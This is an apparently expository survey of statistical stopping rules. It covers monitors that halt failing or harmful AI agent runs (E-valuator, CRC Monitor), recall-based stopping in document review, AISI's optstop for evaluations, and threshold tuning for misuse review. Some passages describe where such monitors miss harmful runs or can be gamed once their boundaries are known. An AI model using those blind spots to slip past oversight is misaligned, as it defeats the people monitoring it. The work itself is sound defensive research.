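The limit holds only if wrong answers in use don't tend to score higher than those in the pool. In a test on programming tasks, rules that stopped once the score was confident or stable often released wrong answers too early. A calibrated threshold on individual scores could be too cautious when no single score was decisive. The e-process made fewer early mistakes and still released answers to many tasks that the system could eventually solve.

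### E-valuator and the history of scores

E-valuator (Sadhuka and colleagues, December 2025, revised May 2026) is a method for stopping AI agents that are failing. It estimates the likelihood ratio from labelled examples. A separate model, called a verifier, supplies the scores.

For each step, they train a simple classifier to predict success from all the scores so far. If *g* is the predicted probability of success and *π* is the share of runs that succeed, the estimated ratio is

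(1 − *g*)/*g* × *π*/(1 − *π*)

The first factor is the odds of failure given the scores. The second removes the effect of the base rate. For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 30% chance of success, the ratio is 0.7/0.3 × 0.6/0.4, or 3.5.

Ville's inequality holds for the true ratio but may fail for an estimated one, so Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from order statistics instead. They calibrate it on the highest ratio in each run, so the error limit covers all the looks together.

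E-valuator was tested on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of other questions, with the agents Aviary and OctoTools and the model Claude Sonnet 4. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. The next table gives results for one of them, the general-question dataset HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
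|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's boundary | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's probability of success below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Latest score beyond a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The third rule goes wrong because it confuses a run's chance of success with the chance of stopping a successful run. Sadhuka and colleagues give an extreme example in which a verifier's probabilities are perfectly accurate. It gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of all successful runs, because the low-scoring runs are so numerous that they include about half of the successes.

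Stopping early also reduced computing. On the MATH dataset, the agent answered 57% of problems correctly with no monitor. With E-valuator it kept 86% of that accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, whereas the three rules that used only verifier scores needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Losing about one correct answer in seven to save 16% of the tokens may not be worthwhile unless computing is expensive.

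A few hundred labelled runs were enough for calibration, and results became noisier with 100. But the verifiers were weak, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.59 and 0.70. The results quoted here also allow many false alarms, so they are little guide to how well the method would detect misuse if false alarms were limited to 1%.

### A threshold on the latest score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simpler rule, known as CRC Monitor. It ignores the history and raises an alarm the first time the verifier's latest safety score falls below a fixed threshold. "CRC" stands for conformal risk control, the method that sets the threshold. If a calibration set contains *n* safe runs and a candidate threshold would stop *k* of them, the threshold is acceptable when

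(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The monitor uses the acceptable threshold that stops the most runs. With 1,000 safe runs and a limit of 1%, it may stop nine of them, whereas the binomial rule with a 5% tolerance allows only four. However, CRC gives a weaker guarantee, because it keeps the false alarm rate below the limit only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The rate for any particular set can be higher. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version whose guarantee holds with high probability.

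They compared both versions with E-valuator on mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful content. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of their work, gives approximate figures for a false alarm limit of 20%:

| Data | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by E-valuator | Average alarm point, CRC Monitor | Average alarm point, E-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answers by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
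| MATH, answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The last two columns show how far through a run the alarm came. In the first three rows, the simple rule caught about as many bad runs and caught them at least as early.

The average alarm point covers only the runs that a monitor catches, so a monitor that misses all the hard cases can look fast. The fourth row may therefore not show a real trade of detection for speed. Suppose E-valuator caught the same 32% of harmful conversations as early as CRC Monitor did, and another 22% at an average of 97% of their length. Its overall average would then be 55%, as in the table. The published figures can't rule this out.

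The two studies got different results for the simple rule. The last rule in the HotpotQA table is also a calibrated threshold on the latest score, and it caught less than half as many failing runs as E-valuator. The quality of the scores probably explains much of the difference. On FineHarm, the verifier had been trained for that task, so its latest score contained nearly all the useful information. The Red Teaming verifier, Llama Guard, had no such training, and using the earlier scores helped. On HotpotQA, the verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text. The threshold's false-alarm rate was only 12%, although 40% was allowed, which suggests that many runs had the same few scores.

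In another experiment, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate verifier with the model's own confidence in the words it produced, which takes no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, every monitor did worse, and detection on MATH fell from over 90% to around 50%. Choosing between a simple and a complex rule made much less difference on that dataset. An operator with a good score can therefore start with the simple rule. If the score is poor, improving it will probably help more than modelling its history.

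A threshold on the latest score accounts for repeated checks only because the calibration runs included them too. If an operator sets the threshold to stop 1% of safe ten-step runs and then applies it to fifty-step runs, it will stop 4.9% of the safe ones, assuming false alarms are independent and equally likely at every step. E-valuator's calibrated threshold also requires calibration runs that resemble those in use.

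The limit also applies only to the unit that the operator calibrated. If each run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an account with fifty harmless runs has a 39.5% chance of at least one, just as fifty transcripts would. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors that read a model's internal activity, lists the unit of deployment among the things to check before accepting claims about a monitor.

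### Reading on only while it pays

All these methods start from error rates that the operator has to choose. Decision theory starts from costs instead and asks whether more evidence is worth its price. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, apply this to medical tests. If a needless treatment costs *K* and a missed illness costs *L*, a doctor who must decide now should treat when the probability of illness is above *K*/(*K* + *L*). Before deciding, the doctor compares two quantities:

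- the expected loss from deciding now
- the cost of the next test plus the expected loss from carrying on in the best possible way after it

A doctor should stop testing when the expected loss from deciding now is no larger than the expected loss from continuing to test. The loss from continuing depends on what the doctor would do after the next test and each later one, so the calculation starts at the last possible test and works backwards.

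Looking only one test ahead can give the wrong answer. Suppose an operator loses $10,000 by leaving a violator active and $1,000 by suspending a harmless user, so suspension is justified when the probability of a violation exceeds 9.1%. One account in 1,000 belongs to a violator, and a classifier that costs $0.10 per transcript flags 30% of violators' transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. One flag raises the probability to 0.6% and a second raises it to 3.5%, both too low to justify suspension. Looking one test ahead, the first transcript seems worthless because it can't change the decision on its own.

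Three flags raise the probability to 18%, which is enough to change the decision. Suppose a reviewer checks up to three transcripts per account and stops at the first clean one. This plan costs about 10.5 cents per account on average, because most accounts get only one check. It prevents 27 cents of losses from violators and causes 12.5 cents of harm to harmless users, a gain of 14.5 cents before the cost of the checks. The net gain is about 4 cents per account, even though the first check has no value by itself.

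Foo and Chang tried the approach on four sets of patient records, each with three stages of tests. They set the penalty for a needless treatment at 1 and for a missed illness at 5, or 10 for deaths in intensive care. The total penalty per patient includes both wrong decisions and tests.

| Condition | Area under the curve at stages 1, 2, 3 | Total cost at stages 1, 2, 3 | Cheapest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
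| Breast cancer | 0.985, 0.987, 0.995 | 0.154, 0.152, 0.116 | 3 |
| Heart disease | 0.820, 0.861, 0.898 | 0.486, 0.444, 0.476 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 0.827, 0.839, 0.835 | 0.446, 0.447, 0.478 | 1 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.699, 0.731, 0.770 | 0.918, 0.921, 0.846 | 3 |

Heart disease is the clearest example of why a better prediction may not justify its cost. Imaging raised the area under the curve from 0.861 to 0.898, but it cost 0.04 and reduced the loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008. For diabetes, the second stage left the decision unchanged for about 95% of patients.

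The intensive care result is much weaker evidence. Only 8.6% of those patients died, so treating none of them as high-risk would have given an average loss of 0.86 per patient without any tests. That is lower than the loss at the first two stages and nearly as low as at the third. The model's risk estimates were far too high. At the first stage, they put more than 99% of survivors above the 9.1% treatment threshold. Much of the apparent value of the later tests probably came from correcting this error.

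Foo and Chang describe their test costs as illustrative. Their comparison also uses the same stopping stage for all patients, although the theory allows each patient to stop at a different point. An operator could gain more from that flexibility, because most harmless accounts look harmless almost immediately.

### When the rule for continuing changes behaviour

A rule for investigating people can affect how many of them break the law, whereas a doctor's decision to order another test doesn't affect how many people fall ill. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, shows that this effect on behavior changes when an investigation should continue. He models a legal system in which a court or agency can end a case early or let it proceed at a cost to both the defendant and the government. People consider the chance of a sanction and the cost of defending themselves before deciding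 whether to act. Continuing more cases deters harmful acts, but it also "chills" harmless ones that look similar, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice claims.

For each kind of evidence that might appear at an early stage, the case should continue if

deterrence gain > chilling cost + cost of proceeding

The deterrence gain is the number of harmful acts prevented, multiplied by the net benefit of preventing each one. The number prevented depends on how often harmful acts produce this kind of evidence, how heavy a burden continuing puts on the people responsible, and how many people are close to changing their minds. The chilling cost is calculated the same way for harmless acts. The base rate, which is so important in the other methods, directly affects only the cost of proceeding, because that cost depends on how many acts of each kind still take place.

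Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 borderline accounts at $20 each and finds one violation, preventing a loss of $10,000. Counting only those cases, the operator loses $10,000. If users know about the reviews and this deters two more violations of the same size, the operator gains $10,000 instead. If the reviews also drive away security researchers whose work is worth $15,000, the operator loses $5,000. The evidence on the accounts is the same in all three calculations.

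Kaplow's rule for early stages depends on the cost of the next step as well as the strength of the evidence, so it can't be reduced to a likelihood-ratio threshold. It may be right to drop a case with strong evidence if the next step is very expensive, and to continue a weaker one if the next step is almost free. At the final stage there is no further step to pay for, so the best rule is a likelihood-ratio threshold. Kaplow also finds no general reason for the common legal view that each stage should require stronger evidence than the one before, partly because the costs of earlier stages have already been incurred.

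Higher costs can also, unexpectedly, be a reason to continue a case. A higher cost to the government in one case is a reason to drop it. But if cases are expensive on average, deterring an act saves more, which is a reason to continue. A higher cost to the defendant can favor either choice, because it adds to deterrence, chilling and expense at the same time.

The model is theoretical, and an operator would rarely know how many users are close to changing their behaviour. The effects also depend on what users believe about the rule. A secret review policy deters nobody until people learn of it, but if the operator published the exact boundaries, a violator would know how many clean transcripts it takes to get cleared.

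## Deciding when to stop reading a ranked queue

A reviewer can use Wald's test to decide when to stop gathering evidence about one account. A team reading through a million transcripts from the highest score down also has to decide when to end the whole search for violations. Violations become rarer further down the list, and nobody knows how many are left.

Lawyers and medical researchers have worked on this problem longest. In litigation, one side may have to hand over every relevant document in a collection of several hundred thousand emails. In a systematic review, which combines the published studies on a question, researchers screen thousands of abstracts to find the few relevant ones. Both groups use technology-assisted review, in which a model ranks the documents, people read a batch from the top, and the model usually learns from their judgements before it ranks the rest again.

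The goal is normally a detection rate, which this field calls recall, such as 80% of the relevant documents. Courts have sanctioned parties that missed their stated targets (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*), but reading more documents after reaching the target wastes money. In the running example, a team that knew when it had reached 80% would stop after about 7,060 transcripts, if the violations are spread evenly within each band of scores.

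### Rules based on the pattern of finds

The simplest rule is a fixed budget. The team knows the cost in advance, but the stopping point doesn't depend on what it finds. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes how one variant arose. A random sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unread to within 2 percentage points. Lawyers became so attached to this number that the variant stops a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 more for each relevant one found.

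Other rules stop the review when relevant documents become rare. By an industry convention, reviewers stop when a batch of 200 contains 20 relevant documents or fewer. At 20 in 200, they read about ten documents to find each relevant one, so the convention is the cost rule for thresholds with a cutoff of 10%. The cutoff in the example was 0.25%. The first 200 transcripts would contain about 12 violations, so reviewers who followed the convention would stop after one batch.

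Reviewers can also stop after a set number of consecutive misses. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) mentions a method that stops after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. In the example, violations make up 6% of the top band, so the chance of 50 misses in a row after any one violation is only 4.5%. But because the band contains 60 violations, the team would stop before the end of it more than nine times in ten.

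A rule of 200 consecutive misses almost always gets the team through the top band. In the next band, where 30 of 9,089 transcripts are violations, the chance that the first 200 are all harmless is

(1 − 30/9,089)²⁰⁰ ≈ 52%

The team then stops with 40 violations unread. If it finds one before reaching the limit, the count of misses restarts with roughly the same odds, so on average it finds only one more violation before it stops. Requiring 900 misses would reduce the chance of stopping at the first gap to about 5%. But the band has 30 such gaps, so the team would still stop before the last violation about three times in four.

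The knee method locates the bend in a curve that plots relevant documents found against documents read. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, and the bend is the point furthest from a straight line between the curve's start and its current end. The method divides the slope before the bend by the slope after it, adding one to the number of later finds to avoid dividing by zero. Its inventors, Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, stop a review when this ratio reaches 6 if reviewers have found at least 150 relevant documents. With fewer finds, the ratio must reach 156 minus the number found.

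In the example, reviewers using a fixed ratio of 6 would stop after about 100 misses in the second band. With 60 finds, the adjusted rule requires a ratio of 96, so they read the whole band and about 17,000 transcripts below it. The budget method, a more cautious variant, also requires them to have read a number of transcripts equal to ten times the collection size divided by the number of finds.

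| Rule | Transcripts read | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| A batch of 200 with 20 finds or fewer | 200 | 12 |
| 50 misses in a row | 330 | 20 |
| Fixed budget | 1,000 | 60 |
| Knee method, fixed ratio of 6 | 1,100 | 60 |
| 200 misses in a row | 1,300 | 61 |
| 2,399 rule | 2,500 | 65 |
| Ideal stop for 80% | 7,060 | 80 |
| Knee method, adjusted ratio | 27,000 | 90 |
| Budget method | 110,000 | 91 |

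These figures are approximate averages. They differ so much because each rule has built-in numbers that suited collections with far more relevant documents. A team that borrows a rule should first test it on old cases with a similar base rate.

### How the rules did in 450 trial reviews

Yang and colleagues compared ten stopping rules on a fifth of a collection of 804,414 Reuters news articles. They simulated reviewers looking for the articles in each of 45 categories, which ranged from rare to common and from easy to hard. They used ten different starting documents for each category, for a total of 450 runs.

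The next table shows five of the rules. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the recall achieved and the goal. The cost is a multiple of the cost of stopping at the ideal point. For runs that stopped too early, it includes the further reading needed to reach the goal.

| Rule | Error, 70% goal | Cost, 70% goal | Error, 90% goal | Cost, 90% goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
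| A batch with 20 finds or fewer | 50 points | 13.72 | 63 points | 10.34 |
| 2,399 rule | 26 points | 3.76 | 30 points | 3.42 |
| Knee method | 18 points | 2.42 | 17 points | 2.36 |
| Budget method | 18 points | 4.02 | 14 points | 3.35 |
| QuantCI | 21 points | 2.38 | 14 points | 3.35 |

QuantCI is a rule that Yang and colleagues devised. It uses the probability of relevance *p* that the ranking model gives each document, and estimates recall as

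(sum of *p* over documents read) / (sum of *p* over all documents)

Reviewers stop when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval around this estimate reaches the goal. The rule's main advantage is that it works for any goal. The knee method was designed for a goal of 70%. With a goal of 10%, it required 21.5 times the ideal review effort, compared with 6 times for QuantCI.

Even the best rules in the table were typically off by 14 to 21 points and took more than twice the ideal review effort. With a goal of 90%, QuantCI often stopped too late. Its estimate was very uncertain while the last few relevant documents were still unread, so the lower end of the interval was slow to reach the goal. A simpler version that ignores the interval stopped before reaching the goal, because the model underestimated how many relevant documents were left and so overestimated recall. Errors in the model's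 probabilities would matter much more if violations were rarer. In the example, the true share of violations among the 989,911 transcripts scored below 60 is about 0.001%. If the model gave each of them a probability of 0.1%, it would estimate 990 unread violations instead of 10. Checking a probability as small as 0.001% against real labels would require reading hundreds of thousands of transcripts.

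### Counting known violations

A team can avoid relying on the model's probabilities by hiding a random set of known violations in the queue and counting how many the reviewers rediscover. In Cormack and Grossman's target rule, someone first reads random documents until they have found ten relevant ones. The main review stops when reviewers have found all ten. If reviewers had reached only 74% of the relevant documents, the chance that all ten were among them would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that its recall is at least 74%.

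Lewis and colleagues show that a looser rule, stopping at "80% recall" once reviewers have found eight of the ten, usually stops too early. True recall at that point averages 8/11, or about 73%, and falls short of 80% about two times in three. The share of the ten that reviewers have found is sometimes above the true recall and sometimes below it, by chance. Because the team checks after every batch and stops the first time the share is high enough, it tends to stop when the share is above the true recall. This is the problem of repeated looks again, now with one sample tested many times.

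Lewis and colleagues remove the bias by fixing in advance how many known positives reviewers must find. With *r* known positives and a recall goal of *t*, the required number is the smallest *j* for which

Σ C(*r*, *k*) *t*ᵏ (1 − *t*)ʳ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = *j* − 1, is at least 95%

The reasoning is the same as in Tong and colleagues' method for capping false positives, with positions in the queue in place of scores. For a recall of 80%, it gives these numbers:

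| Known positives | Number reviewers must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A larger set of known positives takes more reading to collect but lets the main review stop sooner, because reviewers no longer have to continue until they find the last known positive, even if it is near the bottom of the list. In a test on nine Reuters categories, with 100 random samples of each size, the largest amount of reading required for one category was 14 times as great with 14 known positives as with 30. For a rare category that was easy to rank, a set of 14 required the least reading, because finding each known positive meant reading about 410 irrelevant documents and the whole review was short anyway.

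The method is impractical when only one transcript in 10,000 is a violation. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find ten violations. There is also about a two-in-three chance that at least one of the ten scores below 60, in which case reviewers would have to continue into the last 989,911 transcripts. An operator could plant synthetic attacks instead, but the guarantee would then cover only attacks that rank like the planted ones.

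### Sampling what nobody has read

Many teams read until they no longer find relevant documents, then check a random sample of the unread ones. If the sample contains nothing relevant, they end the review. Lawyers call this "accept on zero".

To see how much a clean sample proves, suppose a share *p* of the unread cases are violations. A random sample of *n* cases then contains none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence is the one for which

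(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is known as the rule of three. (It also gave the minimum size of a calibration set, roughly 3/*α*.)

Suppose the team has read every transcript scored 60 or more, then reads 3,000 random transcripts from the rest and finds no violations. The upper limit on the share of violations in the rest is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which allows up to about 990 violations among the 989,911 transcripts. The true number is 10. The 90 violations already found could therefore be 90% of the total or 8%, and the team can't tell which from the sample. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the violations they read, the limit rises to about 1,240.

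A clean sample was also the expected result, since 97% of samples this size would miss all ten violations. To reduce the limit to 10, the team would need a clean sample of about 250,000 transcripts, but a sample that large would probably contain two or three of the ten real violations.

Estimating recall itself takes even more reading. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. Finding that many means reading about 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant, and 3.85 million if one in 10,000 is relevant, which is nearly four times the number of transcripts in the example.

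Samples are much more useful when they are drawn from just below the point where reviewers stopped. If the team had stopped at a score of 80, a random sample of 900 from the next band down would have had a 96% chance of containing at least one violation. The team could have used the result to decide whether to move the threshold.

The 95% applies to one sample, and teams rarely draw only one. If the sample contains a relevant document, the usual practice is to add the sample to the model's training data, read on for a while and draw a new sample. If enough relevant documents remain that a sample has only a 5% chance of containing none, and their number hardly changes between attempts, a team that makes up to ten attempts has a 40% chance of drawing a clean sample by luck and stopping.

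Testing the old sample again is worse, because once reviewers have dealt with the violations in it, it has none left, no matter how many remain elsewhere.

### Modelling the decline in finds

A different approach is to fit a curve to the falling rate of finds and extend it over the unread part of the queue. The curve is the rate of a "counting process", a statistical model of how many events occur in an interval. In Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, the procedure is:

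1. Read the top 2.5% of the ranking.
2. Calculate the share of relevant documents at several points in the part already read, and fit a declining curve to those shares.
3. Use the curve to estimate, with 95% confidence, how many relevant documents remain.
4. Stop if the number found is high enough for the recall goal. Otherwise read another 2.5% and repeat.

The curve can be badly wrong if relevant documents appear late in the ranking. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson therefore trained a classifier on the documents already read, applied it to the unread ones, and fitted the curve to both, which requires no extra reading. They tested the method on six collections: three sets of medical reviews from the CLEF evaluation campaigns, two collections of emails and the Reuters articles. The table shows results for four of these collections, with a recall goal of 90%.

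| Collection | Share read, curve alone | Share read, with classifier | Recall, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEF 2017 medical reviews | 28.1% | 15.3% | 98.9% |
| Jeb Bush's emails as governor | 5.9% | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| Enron emails | 42.5% | 8.8% | 97.2% |
| Reuters articles | 19.3% | 3.8% | 97.2% |

Adding the classifier saved a lot of reading with little loss of recall, and using its scores instead of its yes-or-no labels made almost no difference. But the results are limited evidence that the method stops at the right time. Average recall was well above the goal in every collection, and reviews of the Bush emails stopped after an average of 2.8% of the collection, so most must have stopped at the first check, at 2.5%. Because the method can't stop before then, it's hard to tell how well it would choose among earlier points. In the running example, the first 2.5% is 25,000 transcripts,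 which already includes everything scored 60 or more.

The method can also stop too early. Relevant documents are rare, so a classifier can look accurate while labeling nearly everything irrelevant. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson gave the rarer class more weight in training to counter this. Without the extra weight, the Enron reviews stopped at the first check with an average recall of 79.3%, and none reached 90%. The imbalance is much more extreme for an operator looking for one transcript in 10,000.

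Two years later, the same researchers tried training a program to decide when to stop. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, let it practise on rankings in which the relevant documents were already known. After each batch it received the share of relevant documents in the batches read so far, a classifier's estimates for the rest, and the recall goal. If the goal was reached at batch *T* of *B*, stopping at batch *i* earned

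(*i*/*T*)ᵐ if *i* ≤ *T*, or ((*B* − *i*)/(*B* − *T*))ⁿ if *i* > *T*

The exponents *m* and *n* set the penalties for stopping early and late. With *m* = 4 and *n* = 0.25, stopping halfway to the goal scores 0.06, while stopping halfway between the goal and the end of the list scores 0.84. Those values suit a medical reviewer who must not miss studies. A lawyer worried about cost could choose values that penalize late stopping more heavily than early stopping. The researchers report that the method did well against several earlier rules on the same six collections. However, it learned from other topics in the same or a similar collection, and an operator looking for a new kind of violation may have no such examples.

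### Stopping when the conclusion has settled

All these rules aim to find a certain share of the relevant documents, but a reader may only want an answer. A doctor who wants to know whether a blood test detects at least 75% of infections may not need every study. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) used 135 questions from the CLEF medical reviews to test rules that stop when the answer looks clear.

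The main rule, Confidence Boundary, updates the combined estimate after each relevant study and stops when its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold. A simpler rule, Harmonic Shrinkage, does not use the interval. It stops when all estimates so far are outside a margin around the threshold. The margin shrinks as studies accumulate, but it starts so narrow that, with a threshold of 75%, a single study reporting a detection rate of 82% is enough to end the review.

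The table gives results for the detection rates of the medical tests.

| Rule | Documents left unread | Relevant documents found | Same conclusion as all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence Boundary | 74.1% | 41.5% | 92.6% |
| Harmonic Shrinkage | 93.3% | 17.5% | 80.7% |
| Knee method, ratio of 2 | 74.7% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Target rule with 3 known positives | 48.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A review can thus miss more than half the relevant studies and usually still give the right answer. But on this question the knee method saved as much reading as Confidence Boundary and agreed with the full evidence more often. Confidence Boundary had a clearer advantage on the tests' false positive rates, where it left 85.3% of documents unread, compared with 74.7% for the knee method, though it agreed with the full evidence less often (97.0% of the time, compared with 99.3%). It also checks a 95%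 interval after every study, so it has repeated opportunities to stop on a chance result.

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) extends this work by proposing to stop at the point that maximises the expected value of the decision the review is for, given the decision-maker's costs and risks.

Ecologists have a similar problem with recordings and photographs. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating where a species lives and which conditions affect its presence. A classifier scores each recording, and experts check some of them. The method picks the recordings whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about those estimates, rather than starting with the highest scores.

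Haucke and colleagues compared two stopping rules. The expected-gain rule stops the review when even the most useful unread recording would add little information relative to a reference level. The posterior-shift rule stops it when new labels no longer change the model's estimates much. Under both rules, the condition must hold for two steps in a row. The researchers replayed completed reviews and plotted the share of the review budget used against the loss, defined as the gap between agreement with fully labelled data at stopping and the best agreement in that run. Stricter settings used more of the budget and had smaller losses. Looser settings stopped the review before some conclusions had stabilised, particularly those about what makes a species easy to detect.

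For a typical bird species, checking 75 of 1,302 recordings was enough to come close to the conclusions from complete labels, which would reduce the work from 217 hours to 12.5. Checking the highest scores first took 175 recordings to get that close. These counts come from comparison with the complete labels, though, so they show what a perfectly timed stop would save. The study included only the 50 most common birds and the 25 most common species in the photographs.

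### Early stopping in AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same idea to save computing when it tests AI models. An evaluation usually runs every task a fixed number of times. AISI's free tool optstop, which Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes, ends the runs early under either of two conditions:

- **Precision:** the 97% credible interval for the model's score (the range that contains the true score with 97% probability, according to the statistical model) is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points.
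- **Stabilisation:** the interval has almost stopped narrowing, so more runs would add little.

Optstop applies these conditions to single tasks and to groups of tasks. Pilditch tested it in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, combining three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. He ran all the trials and compared the full results with those at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at that point differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

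Savings were largest for continuous scores, averaging 95%, compared with 73% for pass-or-fail results. Another advantage of graded scores over flags is that they give more information per trial. All the savings in these tests came from the precision rule or its equivalent for rubric scores. Pilditch tested stabilisation separately, with much looser settings than the defaults, so there is little evidence on how it behaves in normal use.

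AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that early stopping is riskiest when a model almost always fails, because a single success may be what the evaluators are looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings tested this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%.

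A separate test on synthetic data compared optstop with and without the safeguard. The model succeeded in 0.65% of trials. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated a success rate of 2.7%. With it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But the test set the safeguard to apply below 10%, and the default is 1%. Because 2.7% is above the default, the safeguard might not have prevented the early stop with normal settings.

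### Why a settled result can hide a rare case

A stable result is a sensible reason to stop reading when the goal is to estimate an average. Another typical study barely changes the estimated accuracy of a blood test, and another recording of a common bird barely changes the map of where it lives. A search for a stolen customer database is different because a single transcript can change the answer from no to yes, even if no earlier transcript contained any sign of the theft.

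Suppose reviewers have read every transcript scored 60 or more, then read another 10,000 without finding a violation. The result would pass any test of stability, but it is weak evidence that no violations remain. Finding nothing is certain if none remain, but still has a 90% chance if ten do. The result therefore multiplies the odds that none remain, rather than ten, by only about 1.1.

A precision target can be just as misleading. By the rule of three, 60 random transcripts without a violation are enough to put the violation rate between 0 and 5%. This range is 5 percentage points wide and allows up to 50,000 violations in a million transcripts. Making the target five times stricter, as optstop's safeguard does, would require 300 clean transcripts and still allow up to 10,000 violations. An operator using such a rule to search for rare violations would have to base the width on how many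 missed violations it could accept. For a limit of 100 in a million, the width would be 0.01 percentage points, and reaching it would take about 30,000 random transcripts with no violations.

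## Changing the threshold between rounds

A team that has stopped reading can use the labels it collected to choose a threshold for the next round. The procedure has five steps:

1. Store the score of every case, flagged or not, and the version of the classifier that produced it.
2. Read the flagged cases and record the verdicts.
3. Read a random sample of cases from just below the threshold.
4. Estimate the yield of each band of scores, which is the share of its cases that are violations.
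5. Move the threshold so that it takes in every band worth reading, and record why.

The written reasons for changing a threshold matter when someone later compares two rounds. If a team finds 60 violations one month and 90 the next, misuse may have grown by half, or the team may have lowered its risk-score threshold from 80 to 60.

### Estimating the yield of the next band

In the first round, reviewers read the 1,000 transcripts scored 80 or more and found 60 violations, about one for every 17 transcripts read. The next band, the 9,089 transcripts scored 60 to 79, contains about one violation for every 303 transcripts, but the reviewers don't know this yet. To estimate the rate, they read 900 transcripts chosen at random from the band. This sample should contain about three violations.

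Banks that monitor transactions for money laundering call this "below-the-line" testing, according to *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a Delft master's thesis co-supervised by Rabobank staff. U.S. Bank's samples from just below its cut-off were an example. In "above-the-line" testing, the analyst reads a sample of alerts to see whether so few deserve attention that the threshold should be raised.

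Three violations are enough to suggest the yield but not to pin it down. Vis calculates the uncertainty with the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. If a sample of *n* cases contains *k* violations, the 95% confidence interval runs between the two values of *p* that satisfy

lower limit: Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*, equals 2.5%

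upper limit: Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*, equals 2.5%

For three violations in 900, the limits are 0.07% and 0.97%. The band could therefore contain anywhere from 6 to 88 violations, and finding each one could take anywhere from 103 to about 1,450 readings. (A common textbook formula based on the normal distribution gives −0.04% to 0.71%, and a negative yield is impossible. Vis notes that such formulas are inaccurate when the expected number of finds is below five.)

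This interval is often too wide for applying the cost rule. In the example, the band is worth reading if its yield is above 0.25% at $20 a review, or above 0.625% at $50, and both values lie inside the interval. The sample is enough to decide whether to read the band only if a review costs less than about $5.50 or more than about $78, and even then only if the people who read the sample miss nothing in it.

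A team that moved its threshold after every sample would also be reacting partly to chance. About one sample in five would contain no more than one violation, and about one in fourteen would contain six or more. Combining samples reduces the influence of chance. Four monthly samples with 12 violations in 3,600 readings give an interval of 0.17% to 0.58%, which rules out reading the band at $50 a review but doesn't settle the decision at $20.

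Vis distinguishes between sampling a single band and sampling everything below the threshold. In the example, a sample of 900 transcripts from the 60 to 79 band has a 96% chance of including a violation, while a sample of 900 from all 999,000 transcripts below 80 has a 3.5% chance. Vis's main measure of performance, the share of violations below the threshold, has the same weakness as Deng's limit on fraud among approved payments, because a limit does little if it is above the base rate.

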